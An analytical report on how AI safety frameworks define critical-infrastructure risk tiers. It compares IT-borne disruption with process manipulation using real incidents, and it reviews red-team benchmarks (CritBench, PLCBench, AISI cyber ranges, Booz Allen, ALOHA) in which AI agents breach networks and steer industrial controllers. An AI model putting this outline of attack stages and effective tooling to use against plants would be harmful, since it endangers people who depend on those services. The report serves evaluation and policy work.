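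China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, discusses attackers and operators separately. For attackers, it describes the danger in terms of what AI can do, such as finding flaws or writing malicious code. For operators, it lists energy, telecommunications, finance and transport as fields in which an AI system's own errors could have serious effects. The framework also proposes grading AI risks by the setting in which a system operates, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. This grading covers both target and capability, but the framework is guidance and does not explain how a developer should weigh a capable model in a harmless setting against a simple one in a power station.

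The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people supported at its launch in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits AI must never cross. One of its suggested limits is a ban on the uncontrolled release of "cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". Under this wording, whether the ban covers a cyberoffensive agent depends on whether the agent could disrupt critical infrastructure.

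Read literally, the measure "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" would include many weak agents. An agent that could find exposed controllers and try factory passwords might have disrupted several Minnesota water systems, and so would qualify. A negotiator could avoid this by specifying a well-defended target, a minimum number of people affected, or both.

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber agency and several partners, including the NCSC, published principles for using AI in operational technology (OT). They advise operators to understand the technology's risks, check whether a plant needs AI, set up oversight, and build in safe ways for the AI to fail. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. The principles are not about attackers' models and contain no severity tiers. They are mainly useful to a drafter as a description of how AI could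 damage a plant without an attacker.

In April 2026, Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), issued advice on attackers' use of AI models in response to the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and similar models. The advice applies to small businesses as well as infrastructure operators. ASD (2026) reports that the model often failed to make progress where testers had separated parts of a network, "particularly between IT and operational technology", and concludes that existing defences still slow down attacks that use AI. On the AI Security Institute's industrial range, however, the model got stuck in the IT sections, so the test provides little evidence about whether a barrier in front of the control equipment would have stopped it.

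### Classifying the texts

The table shows what each text is about and how it ranks severity. Classifying the texts took some judgement, especially where they list several factors without specifying how much each one counts. Texts about operators' AI mostly rank severity by target, since the operator knows where the system will run. None of the texts about attackers' models ranks it by target alone.

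| Text | Use of the word "infrastructure" | Ranks mainly by |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | AI running inside it | Target |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Damage to report | Consequence, with infrastructure as one type of harm |
| EU AI Act, recital 110 | Attacks, and AI with access to equipment | Capability |
| EU code, cyber offence | Attacks | Capability, with critical systems as a minimum |
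| EU code, reporting deadlines | Damage to report | Consequence, with the shortest deadline for infrastructure |
| Executive Order 14110, model definition (revoked) | Not mentioned | Capability |
| DHS guidelines, 2024 | Attacks, and AI running inside it | Target, without tiers |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Sharing information about threats | Capability for model tests, without tiers |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Attacks | Consequence, limited by target |
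| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as amended | Not mentioned in the cyber clause | Consequence, limited to autonomous conduct |
| OECD definitions | Damage to record | Consequence |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Mainly AI running inside it | Target and capability, together with scale of use |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Attacks | Capability, measured by target |
| CISA and partners, 2025 | AI running inside it | Target, without tiers |
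| ASD advice, 2026 | Attacks | Capability, without tiers |

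## Shutting down a service through its IT versus manipulating the physical process

Few of the texts that mention attacks on infrastructure specify how the attack has to work. An attacker could cut off a town's water by locking the water company's office computers until it could no longer operate, or by making its pumps run wrongly. The first is IT-borne disruption, the loss of an essential service through an attack on IT, with no manipulation of control equipment. The second is process manipulation, the use of control equipment to make a physical process behave harmfully. Many real attacks fall between the two, so a definition written with only these two in mind will be hard to apply.

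### From a locked office to an overflowing tower

The small town's water tower can illustrate the range.

| What the attacker does | What happens at the tower | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts the office computers that staff use to order treatment chemicals | The pump runs until the chemicals run out | IT-borne disruption |
| Encrypts the office computers, and managers fear the pump is next | Managers stop the pump themselves | Precautionary shutdown |
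| Freezes the operator's screen | The PLC goes on filling the tower, but nobody can see the depth | Loss of view |
| Stops the PLC's program and locks staff out | The pump no longer responds to the depth or to the operator | Loss of control |
| Erases the PLC's own software | Staff work the pump by hand until they can replace the PLC | Destruction of a control device |
| Changes the set points and shows the operator a normal depth | The tower overflows and nobody notices | Process manipulation |

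The rows are ordered by how close the attack gets to the physical process, not by severity. A precautionary shutdown counts as IT-borne disruption because the attacker never touches the control equipment, even though the company stops the pump. Loss of view may do no harm for hours, since the PLC works without a screen, but staff who can't see the depth may decide it is safer to stop the pump.

Destroying a PLC is the hardest case to classify because the attacker has reached control equipment but doesn't need to know what it controls. Someone who erased the software on a hundred PLCs might not know whether they ran pumps or car park barriers.

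### Breaking in, then building an effect

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) describes breaking into a plant and manipulating its physical process as separate stages of an attack. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps an attacker has to complete, each of which gives the defender a chance to interrupt the attack. Lockheed Martin analysts applied the idea to computer intrusions in 2011, and Assante and Lee added a second stage for industrial targets.

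In Stage 1, the intrusion, the attacker researches the organisation, gets in, sets up a way to send commands and looks around. This is much like ordinary spying. Much of what the attacker needs to learn about the plant may be on the office network or at a supplier. Kim Zetter told the House Committee on Homeland Security that defenders often can't tell espionage from preparation for sabotage, and that an intruder who came to spy can change purpose later. Some attackers never complete this stage, as happened at the water utility in Monterrey.

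In Stage 2, the attacker develops an effect for a particular plant, tests it on similar equipment and then delivers it. Most of this work happens on the attacker's own premises, where the victim can't see it, and it may take a long time. Testing a serious effect can require buying the same industrial equipment the victim uses, and Assante and Lee suggest that governments could watch for such purchases.

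The difficulty of Stage 2 depends on what the attacker wants to do. Assante and Lee rate simple disruption as much easier than making a process behave in a planned way, and keeping the ability to do so again as harder still. The attacker has to understand the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the safety system. Even a command that the controller accepts may have no effect, because the controller's own program can overwrite it. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this problem in its tests of AI agents.

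An attacker who finds a controller on the open internet can skip most of Stage 1, as probably happened in Minnesota, and most of Stage 2 is unnecessary if the attacker only wants to shut something down. An intruder may also cause an outage by accident during Stage 1, since just scanning a plant's network can make sensitive equipment fail.

### Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare

In May 2021, criminals broke into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They logged in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, then encrypted business computers with ransomware. The company shut down the whole pipeline because it feared the attackers might reach the controls, though investigators found no sign that they had. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and restarted the line after five days. By then, many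 petrol stations in the south-east had run dry, partly because of panic buying.

Colonial is the standard example of a precautionary shutdown. The disruption depended less on the attackers' skill than on how much the company trusted the separation between its office network and its pipeline controls. A company confident in that separation might have kept pumping, although some press reports at the time suggested that Colonial was also worried about its ability to bill customers.

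The attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 disrupted services for longer and involved no industrial equipment. Change, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and prescriptions between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Criminals again used a stolen password on a remote-access system that didn't require a second login check. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems on 21 February. Many pharmacies couldn't process insurance normally for about two weeks, and some claims services took months to recover. In a survey by the American Hospital Association that March, 74 percent of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. Because these hospitals all depended on Change, the attack could disrupt their work without anyone hacking them directly.

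### Attacks that reached control equipment

Stuxnet is the clearest case of process manipulation. According to Zetter's testimony, it had two known versions. One closed valves on Iran's uranium centrifuges so that pressure built up inside them, and the other changed how fast they spun. Both recorded several weeks of normal readings, then played them back to the operators during the sabotage. The valve version also disabled the safety system.

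Stuxnet's developers had clearly done extensive Stage 2 work. The program spread to millions of computers but sabotaged only systems that matched the equipment at one plant. Zetter believes the developers wanted to wear down the centrifuges gradually, because sudden destruction would have looked suspicious. Stuxnet went undetected for three years and reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

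Attackers took a cruder approach to Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015. After months inside the networks of three electricity distributors, they took over the operators' control screens and opened circuit breakers at substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours. The attackers also wiped computers and ruined devices that relayed commands to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. The attack combined manipulation of the physical process with loss of control and the destruction of control devices.

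A year later, attackers hit a transmission substation near Kyiv with a program, usually known as Industroyer, that could send commands to breakers by itself. Part of the city lost power for about an hour. The attackers also tried and failed to disable protective equipment, which could have let the grid suffer physical damage when engineers restored the power. Dragos later argued that this damage was their aim. If Dragos is right, a well-resourced group with a year's experience of the Ukrainian grid cut the power but failed to cause the physical damage it intended.

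The Triton attackers also failed at the harder task of manipulating the physical process. In 2017 they got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia but triggered two emergency shutdowns, in June and August. Staff treated the June shutdown as an equipment fault. Nobody was hurt, and the August outage lasted days. It is still unclear what the attackers planned to do next. The case is alarming mainly because a plant without a working safety system may not be able to stop an accident, whether or not an attacker causes it.

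In January 2024, attackers used a program that Dragos named FrostyGoop to send false commands to the controllers of a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine. More than 600 apartment buildings went without heating for almost two days in freezing weather. According to Dragos, the attackers had entered the network about nine months earlier. They also replaced the controllers' software with an older version that couldn't report readings, so the company could no longer monitor the system.

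### Poland, December 2025

The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 included several of the intermediate cases. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, describes attacks that day on at least 30 wind and solar farms, during snow and low temperatures. The attackers damaged the controllers that grid companies use to monitor and command the farms' substations. Many of these devices still had default passwords. The grid companies lost remote control, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska calculated that the national grid would have stayed stable even if all of them had stopped.

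The attackers had also spent months inside the IT network of a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. They tried to wipe the plant's computers the same day, but its security software blocked the attempt.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a third part of the attack, which came to light later and affected a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents. The attackers reached the plant from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with its equipment. They shut down a steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system by stopping several PLCs and setting a password that kept staff from restarting them. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was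 short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

The attackers destroyed control devices at the farms and caused a loss of control at the smaller plant. In about a week of studying the plant's network, they found the important controllers but apparently did not learn everything about them. Some of their attempts to reach motor drives failed, most likely because they had misjudged how the drives were set up. CERT Polska found no sign that they tried to run the turbine dangerously.

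The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed the attacks on a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group. This disagreement makes it hard to judge whether the attackers could have done more damage and chose not to.

### Mistaken causes and the Oldsmar case

Managers at the smaller Polish plant first blamed a contractor's engineers, because maintenance was under way. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks that day, and it needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Victims also mistook Triton's first shutdown and the effects of Stuxnet, which went undetected for three years, for ordinary faults. There may be other attacks that nobody has recognised.

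The incident in Oldsmar, Florida, is weak evidence that hackers have tried to poison a water supply, because it may not have been an attack. In February 2021 the local sheriff blamed an intruder for a command to raise the lye level in the city's water. An operator reversed the command within minutes. The FBI later said it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had caused the incident, and in 2023 a former city manager said an employee had probably caused it by mistake.

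### Hospitals and delayed care

Most of the known harm from attacks on hospitals comes through IT rather than physical equipment. When doctors can't see records, scans or blood results, patients wait longer for care. Straw, Kumar and colleagues reviewed 59 studies in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (2026). They found particular risk for patients for whom minutes or hours matter, such as those with strokes or major injuries, and for patients who depend on digital systems and can decline quickly, including people with cancer or diabetes.

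Some of the harms in the review involved equipment, such as radiotherapy machines and fetal monitors. A few of the collected social media posts describe door-entry systems that kept staff from reaching patients. NIST counts card readers on doors as OT, so the boundary between IT and OT is unclear even in a hospital.

WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, reached the English health service on 12 May 2017, although the service was not a specific target. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, report that it infected 34 hospital trusts and disrupted another 46. That evening a researcher found a way to stop it spreading, but hospitals took about a week to recover. Infected trusts cancelled roughly 13,500 outpatient appointments and admitted 6 percent fewer patients. The lost activity was worth £5.9 million.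 Five trusts had to send ambulances elsewhere, but deaths in emergency departments did not detectably rise.

Research on American hospitals did find a rise in deaths. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021 to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. In an earlier draft, McGlave and colleagues counted 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals. At the attacked hospitals, patient numbers fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week and recovered within two to three weeks.

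To estimate deaths, the researchers looked at patients already in hospital when an attack began, since the hospital could not have selected them with the attack in mind. They compared these patients with others who had arrived in the previous five weeks and already left. People still in hospital tend to be sicker than people who have gone home, so their death rates would differ even without an attack. The researchers measured this difference at hospitals not under attack and subtracted it.

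The remaining increase in the death rate was 1.27 percentage points, against an average of about 3.7 percent. Compared with hospitals that criminals attacked later, the increase was 1.40 points. In relative terms, the risk of dying in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent.

These figures are uncertain. The standard errors in Neprash and colleagues' appendix give a 95 percent range of about 0.4 to 2.1 points for the lower estimate. Without the two largest attacks, that estimate falls to 1.15 points and its range just includes zero, though the range for the higher estimate does not. The lower estimate also depends on the choice of comparison hospitals. The earlier draft used a broader group and put it at 0.77 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

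The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have brought forward deaths that would have happened within weeks anyway, or the wider measure may include so many other deaths that a small increase is hard to detect. The researchers found no evidence of extra deaths at neighbouring hospitals, which took in most of the displaced patients.

SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate from the earlier research that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, an average of less than one death per attack. Deaths among other patients would add to the total, but even ten times as many deaths would be below the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

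The WannaCry result does not rule out a rise in deaths about as large as the one in the American study. An average English trust had about 0.3 emergency-department deaths a day, and the margin of error at infected trusts was about 0.1 in either direction, so WannaCry could have raised deaths by around a third without the researchers being able to tell. They also call mortality a crude measure of harm. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that trusts affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017. But a week of disruption could hardly have changed a full-year figure much, so those trusts probably differed in other ways.

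Investigators have linked very few individual deaths to a cyberattack. On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The Independent's *Hospital patient’s death linked to cyber attack on NHS* reports that two hospital trusts had to cancel more than 10,000 appointments. Other laboratories helped for about three months, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm.

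One of those patients died at King's College Hospital. Digital Health's *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* (2025) quotes the hospital trust as saying that "a number of contributing factors" led to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack. This is a weaker claim than saying the attack killed the patient, and a German case from 2020 shows why the difference matters. Newspapers around the world reported that a woman had died because a ransomware attack diverted her ambulance to a more distant hospital, but prosecutors later concluded that she would probably have died anyway.

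### How the two kinds compare

The attacks on Colonial and Change both began with a stolen password. WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, but the infected trusts had not installed the update. Destroying control devices in Poland was not much harder where default passwords were in use, though the attackers did prepare faulty software for one make of controller. Stuxnet took far more skill, and the 2016 Ukrainian attack and Triton both fell short of what the attackers seem to have wanted. The biggest gap in skill is therefore between making equipment stop and making it misbehave in a planned way, both of which happen on the OT side. Zetter thinks Iran's hackers could not build another Stuxnet but don't need one to cause damage.

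IT attacks also transfer more easily between sites. The same ransomware works against a hospital and a shoe company if both use the same software, and WannaCry disrupted hospitals that nobody had targeted. Stuxnet also spread widely, but it was useless against plants with different equipment. Attacks on industrial equipment can still spread where sites are alike. The Polish farms had similar devices and weaknesses, and the attackers partly automated the damage. FrostyGoop uses Modbus, a simple protocol common in industrial plants, so an attacker could reuse much of it. But to cause a particular effect at a new plant, the attacker would have to learn what each value controlled there.

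OT attacks have not always taken longer to reverse than IT attacks. Ukraine's customers had power back within hours in 2015, although the distributors had to manage without some of their remote controls for months. The Polish heating plant recovered quickly from backups. Synnovis and Change took months to recover, even though neither attack broke any machines. An attack that destroyed large transformers or a chemical reactor would probably take longer to reverse than any of these, because physical equipment is harder to replace than deleted files, but none of the attacks described here did that.

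This is partly because many physical processes have a manual fallback. Crews in Ukraine closed breakers by hand, and workers in Braham ran their own pump. Hospitals can go back to paper, but without computers staff can't read a scan or match blood at the usual speed. A company like Change can't process its billions of transactions a year by hand. Manual control helps much less if the operators don't know they need it. Stuxnet hid the problem by showing normal readings, so operators had no reason to take over.

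None of the attacks on control equipment described here is publicly known to have killed anyone. The best evidence of deaths comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals, which criminals carry out with fairly ordinary methods. But this comparison may make process attacks look less dangerous than they are, because there have been few of them and victims may mistake some for faults. Accidents give a better idea of what a successful process attack could do. Zetter cited a 2009 crash on the Washington Metro, which killed nine people and injured 80 after track sensors failed to show that a train was standing at a station. An attacker who could falsify the same signals might cause a similar crash.

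### What each kind of tier would cover

A drafter could limit an infrastructure tier to attacks on OT or extend it to any attack on an essential service. The table shows how each version would apply to the incidents above, taken as examples of what a model might help someone do.

| Incident | Kind of attack | OT tier | Essential-services tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | IT-borne disruption | No | Yes |
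| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Precautionary shutdown | No | Yes |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | IT-borne disruption | No | Yes, if suppliers count |
| Synnovis, 2024 | IT-borne disruption | No | Yes, if suppliers count |
| Stuxnet | Process manipulation | Yes | Doubtful: the public did not depend on the plant |
| Ukraine, 2015 and 2016 | Process manipulation and loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Triton, 2017 | Interference with a safety system | Yes | Depends on the list of services |
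| Lviv, 2024 | Process manipulation and loss of view | Yes | Yes |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Destruction of control devices | Yes | Only if an attack counts when the service continues |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Loss of control | Yes | Only if an attack counts when the service continues |

The OT tier would exclude many of the most harmful outages, including the only attack in the table that a hospital has linked to a patient's death. It would include the attacks on the Polish wind and solar farms, where no customer lost electricity. A drafter might accept this if the tier were meant to prevent a rare disaster, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, but not if it were meant to protect people from losing services they depend on.

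The essential-services tier, by contrast, is too broad. It would cover Colonial, WannaCry and Synnovis, but also a great deal of ordinary ransomware. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* cites research finding that nearly 75 percent of ransomware attacks on American hospitals affected patient care in some way. Criminals carried out those attacks between 2016 and 2021, before capable AI models were available to help them. A model could therefore reach the tier by helping with methods that many criminals already use. Requiring a long outage would exclude some minor attacks, but not Synnovis, where a criminal gang disrupted blood tests for about three months without manipulating any industrial process.

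## What controlled tests show about AI skill against industrial systems

To cause damage through control equipment, an attacker has to know how the equipment works, get through the networks in front of it, send it commands it accepts, and keep the process in a harmful state. In tests during 2025 and 2026, AI models managed each of these steps to some degree. But most researchers tested only one or two steps at a time, and they used simulated or laboratory equipment, usually with nobody defending it.

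### Knowledge of industrial equipment

Models do best on questions of fact. CritBench, by Keppler and colleagues, has 81 substation tasks, 60 of which involve no live equipment. In 30 of these, the model reads configuration files from real substation devices, for example to count the protective relays. In the other 30, it interprets recordings of network traffic. With only general-purpose tools, GPT-5.1 solved 96 percent of the file tasks and 85 percent of the traffic tasks. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, solved 47 and 23 percent.

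A contest that Dragos runs for industrial security specialists produced similar results. In *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025*, Alias Robotics, which has a product to promote, reports that its AI agent solved 32 of the 34 challenges without human help before the company paused it halfway through the 48-hour contest. The agent held first place for about an hour early on and finished in the top ten. Players score points by submitting correct answers, so the result is good evidence that an agent can investigate industrial systems quickly but weak evidence that it can control equipment.

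*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a study in which the cybersecurity company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to specific objectives. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete attack plan. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 percent.

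Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the best planners were also the best at hacking ordinary software. The models also didn't have to carry out their plans, and a plan that looks complete can still fail at the plant. But Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, said the researchers guided the models with fairly simple software, and that better software could have raised the scores.

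### Getting through the network

Cooling Tower, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) seven-step industrial cyber range, tests whether a model can reach industrial control equipment from an office network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck on the range's IT sections. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology (OT). According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps.

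In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the same model at a later stage of development, and the AI Security Institute noted that a large jump in ability does not always require a new release. A developer that tests a model once and then keeps improving it could therefore miss the point at which it becomes able to attack a plant.

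Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. The same version completed the institute's 32-step corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts. The industrial range may therefore be harder despite having fewer steps, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

Both ranges were easier to attack than many real systems because they had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) and expected a higher limit to improve the results.

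IT was the obstacle in April, so later progress on office networks is relevant. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, which GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that the agents designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

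The IT sections that stopped two models in the spring would probably not stop Astra. This is an inference from one simulated network to another, and a configuration error made Zero Energy somewhat easier for the models. The range contains no industrial equipment, so it provides no evidence about what Astra would do after reaching a controller.

AI models got closer to the equipment in a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, where they met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models needed just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised network perimeter to an industrial control network, and that they adapted when something blocked them. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they also moved a robot arm within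 minutes.

Booz Allen's result is the best evidence here that a model can go from a network intrusion to moving real machinery. But a model could meet all eight objectives by succeeding once at each, so the result doesn't give a success rate. Moving an arm is also much easier than making a chemical process dangerous, because the attacker doesn't have to overcome a control loop that keeps correcting the change.

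### The effect of specialised tools

The other 21 tasks in CritBench test whether a model can change the settings of a simulated substation device that communicates over real industrial protocols. A task might ask the model to open a circuit breaker or change the level at which a relay cuts the power. Keppler and colleagues then check the device's recorded state instead of relying on the model's report.

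The model attempted the tasks with two sets of tools. One was little more than an ordinary command line. The other added CritLayer, a set of functions that turn simple requests, such as reading a value, into correctly formatted industrial messages.

| Model | Live tasks, general tools | Live tasks, specialised tools | All 81 tasks, general tools | All 81 tasks, specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
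| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 95.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% | 69.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% | 69.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 56.5% |

Specialised tools raised the five models' average success on the live tasks from 41 to 79 percent. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 did better with these tools than GPT-5.1 did without them. A skilled person needs to write such tools only once for many models to use, so a tester who gave a model only general tools could seriously underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

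Keppler and colleagues write that the tools raised overall success from 58.1 to 77.8 percent, but the five models in their table average 65.3 percent without the tools and 83.4 percent with them. The first pair of figures probably covers a different selection of runs. The estimated benefit of the tools is 18 to 20 percentage points with either pair. Keppler and colleagues also give GPT-5.1 an overall score of 86.4 percent, which falls between its scores with and without the tools and so probably mixes the two.

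Keppler and colleagues also write that models did badly on the most harmful live tasks, such as disabling a relay's protection, often because they tried to change values that were read-only. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's 98.1 percent unless the remark applies mainly to runs without the tools.

CritBench tests whether AI models can give valid commands, and the best model tested had nearly mastered this by April 2026. Opening a breaker in the test only changes an entry in a program's records. The test includes no power grid, so it can't show whether anyone would lose electricity, and it leaves out the manufacturers' own software that runs on real relays.

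### Help for human attackers

Two other studies are about how much a model can help people who already know what they want to do. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, built ALOHA, a system that uses Claude to recreate known attacks so that defenders can practise against them. A person enters a written description of an attack, and ALOHA plans and carries out the steps. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a summer 2025 trial on a physical and digital model of a water treatment plant.

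PNNL estimated that recreating an attack took three hours instead of several weeks. SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that some of the attacks had more than 100 steps. When a tool the researchers had prepared failed to get past a Windows security feature, Claude found another known way to do it.

The trial used Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and newer models would probably do better. But the system was repeating attacks that someone had already designed, and its example of resourcefulness involved Windows, not a pump or a controller. The result shows how much time AI can save on attacks whose steps people can already describe. It provides less evidence about the second stage of an industrial attack, in which the attacker must develop an effect for a particular plant.

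*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on tests of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), including some used by water utilities. The security company Forescout found that Claude could help hackers develop attacks on these devices, but people still had to guide it. This is closer to what OpenAI calls meaningful help than to an automated attack, and a test that counts only what an agent can do alone would not measure that help.

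### Holding a process in a harmful state

PLCBench, by Zhou and colleagues, is the most informative of these tests about process manipulation. It connected four real PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulations of four processes: the level in a tank, the temperature of a heater, a mixing tank in which both level and temperature matter, and a set of four linked tanks. Each PLC ran a working control program that responded to simulated sensors and could correct the change a command made, so a command could fail as it might in a plant.

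The AI agent started with network access to the PLC and received a description of the process, a harmful goal and readings from the simulation. It had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which stored values affected the process. It could take up to 100 actions in an hour, and to succeed it had to hold the process in the target state for 30 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues first used their own script to confirm that every goal was achievable. They then ran each of five models three times on each of the 16 pairings of a PLC with a process, for a total of 240 runs.

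| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Changed any stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the target state for 30 seconds | 75 |

In 137 of the 240 runs (57.1 percent), the agent changed a value that the process uses. In 75 of those 137 (54.7 percent), it went on to sustain the effect. Multiplying the two gives the overall success rate:

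(137 ÷ 240) × (75 ÷ 137) = 75 ÷ 240 = 31.3 percent

Of the 165 failures, 98 came before the agent had read any data from the PLC, 62 came after it had changed a relevant value, and five came in between. Once an agent could communicate with a PLC, it nearly always found a relevant value, and the remaining difficulty was controlling the process.

The overall rate hides a large difference between models.

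| Model | Successful runs out of 48 | 95 percent range | Pairings with at least one success, out of 16 | Pairings with three successes, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 (79%) | 67–92% | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 (31%) | 17–46% | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 (19%) | 4–38% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 (17%) | 4–31% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 (10%) | 0–23% | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 achieved just over half of all successes. It sustained the effect in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a value that the process uses, while the other four models did so in 37 of 97. The strongest model's result matters more for a safety threshold than the average, since an attacker would choose the strongest model available.

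The lower scores may understate what those models can do, because Zhou and colleagues counted refusals as failures. They also barred agents from reprogramming the PLCs, which a real attacker might do.

Chance explains only part of the variation in results. If every run had the same 31.3 percent chance of success, about 26 of the 80 combinations of model, PLC and process would have failed all three times, and two or three would have succeeded all three times. In fact, 42 failed every time and 12 succeeded every time. An attacker whose model had failed at one plant would therefore have a lower than average chance of succeeding there on another try, and might do better with a different model or plant.

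### How lasting the obstacles are

Some PLCs were much harder for agents to communicate with than others. Agents read valid data in 118 of 120 runs on two of the PLCs, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two, where only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded. Each PLC uses a different protocol, and some protocols are more familiar or easier to work with.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the four PLCs with a software controller that used one common protocol. In all 60 runs on it, the agent changed a value that the process uses, and in 30 it sustained the effect. They conclude that unfamiliar protocols slow agents down but should not count as a lasting defence. CritBench supports this, because specialised tools removed much of the same difficulty in its tests.

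The agents controlled the process better when they could see more of it. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs with more detailed readings, on three of the processes and the two easier PLCs. The share of agents that sustained the effect after changing a relevant value rose from 44 to 64 percent. Plant operators need such readings too, so Zhou and colleagues suggest keeping them available without giving the people or programs that can see them permission to change settings.

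These results weaken the argument that industrial attacks are especially hard because the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the plant beforehand, as Stuxnet's developers did. In PLCBench, GPT-5.5 worked out much of what it needed during the attack, and its successful runs typically took 38 actions. But it learned by changing values and watching what happened, which in a working plant could set off alarms, trip a safety system or stop the process before the attacker did anything more harmful.

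The goals were also fairly mild. In the single-tank process, the agent had to keep the level above 85 percent, while the controller's own protection started only at 90 percent. A tank that is 86 percent full for half a minute would normally harm nobody. The four-tank process was harder to control because the agent had to raise one tank while keeping another within a narrow band, and only 11 of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value succeeded. PLCBench shows that a model can steer a process against its controller, but it provides much less evidence about whether a model could cause a disaster.

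### Comparing the tests

| Test | Where the AI starts | What counts as success | Main skill measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos | With information about a target | A complete attack plan | Knowledge |
| Dragos contest | With a set of challenges | Correct answers | Knowledge and investigation |
| CritBench, files and traffic | With files and recordings | Correct answers | Knowledge |
| Cooling Tower | Inside a simulated network | Completing all seven steps | IT access, then OT |
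| Booz Allen | At a compromised perimeter, in the timed example | Meeting a set objective, such as moving equipment | IT access and controller interaction |
| PNNL | With a description of a known attack | Repeating it on a model plant | Speed of repeating an attack |
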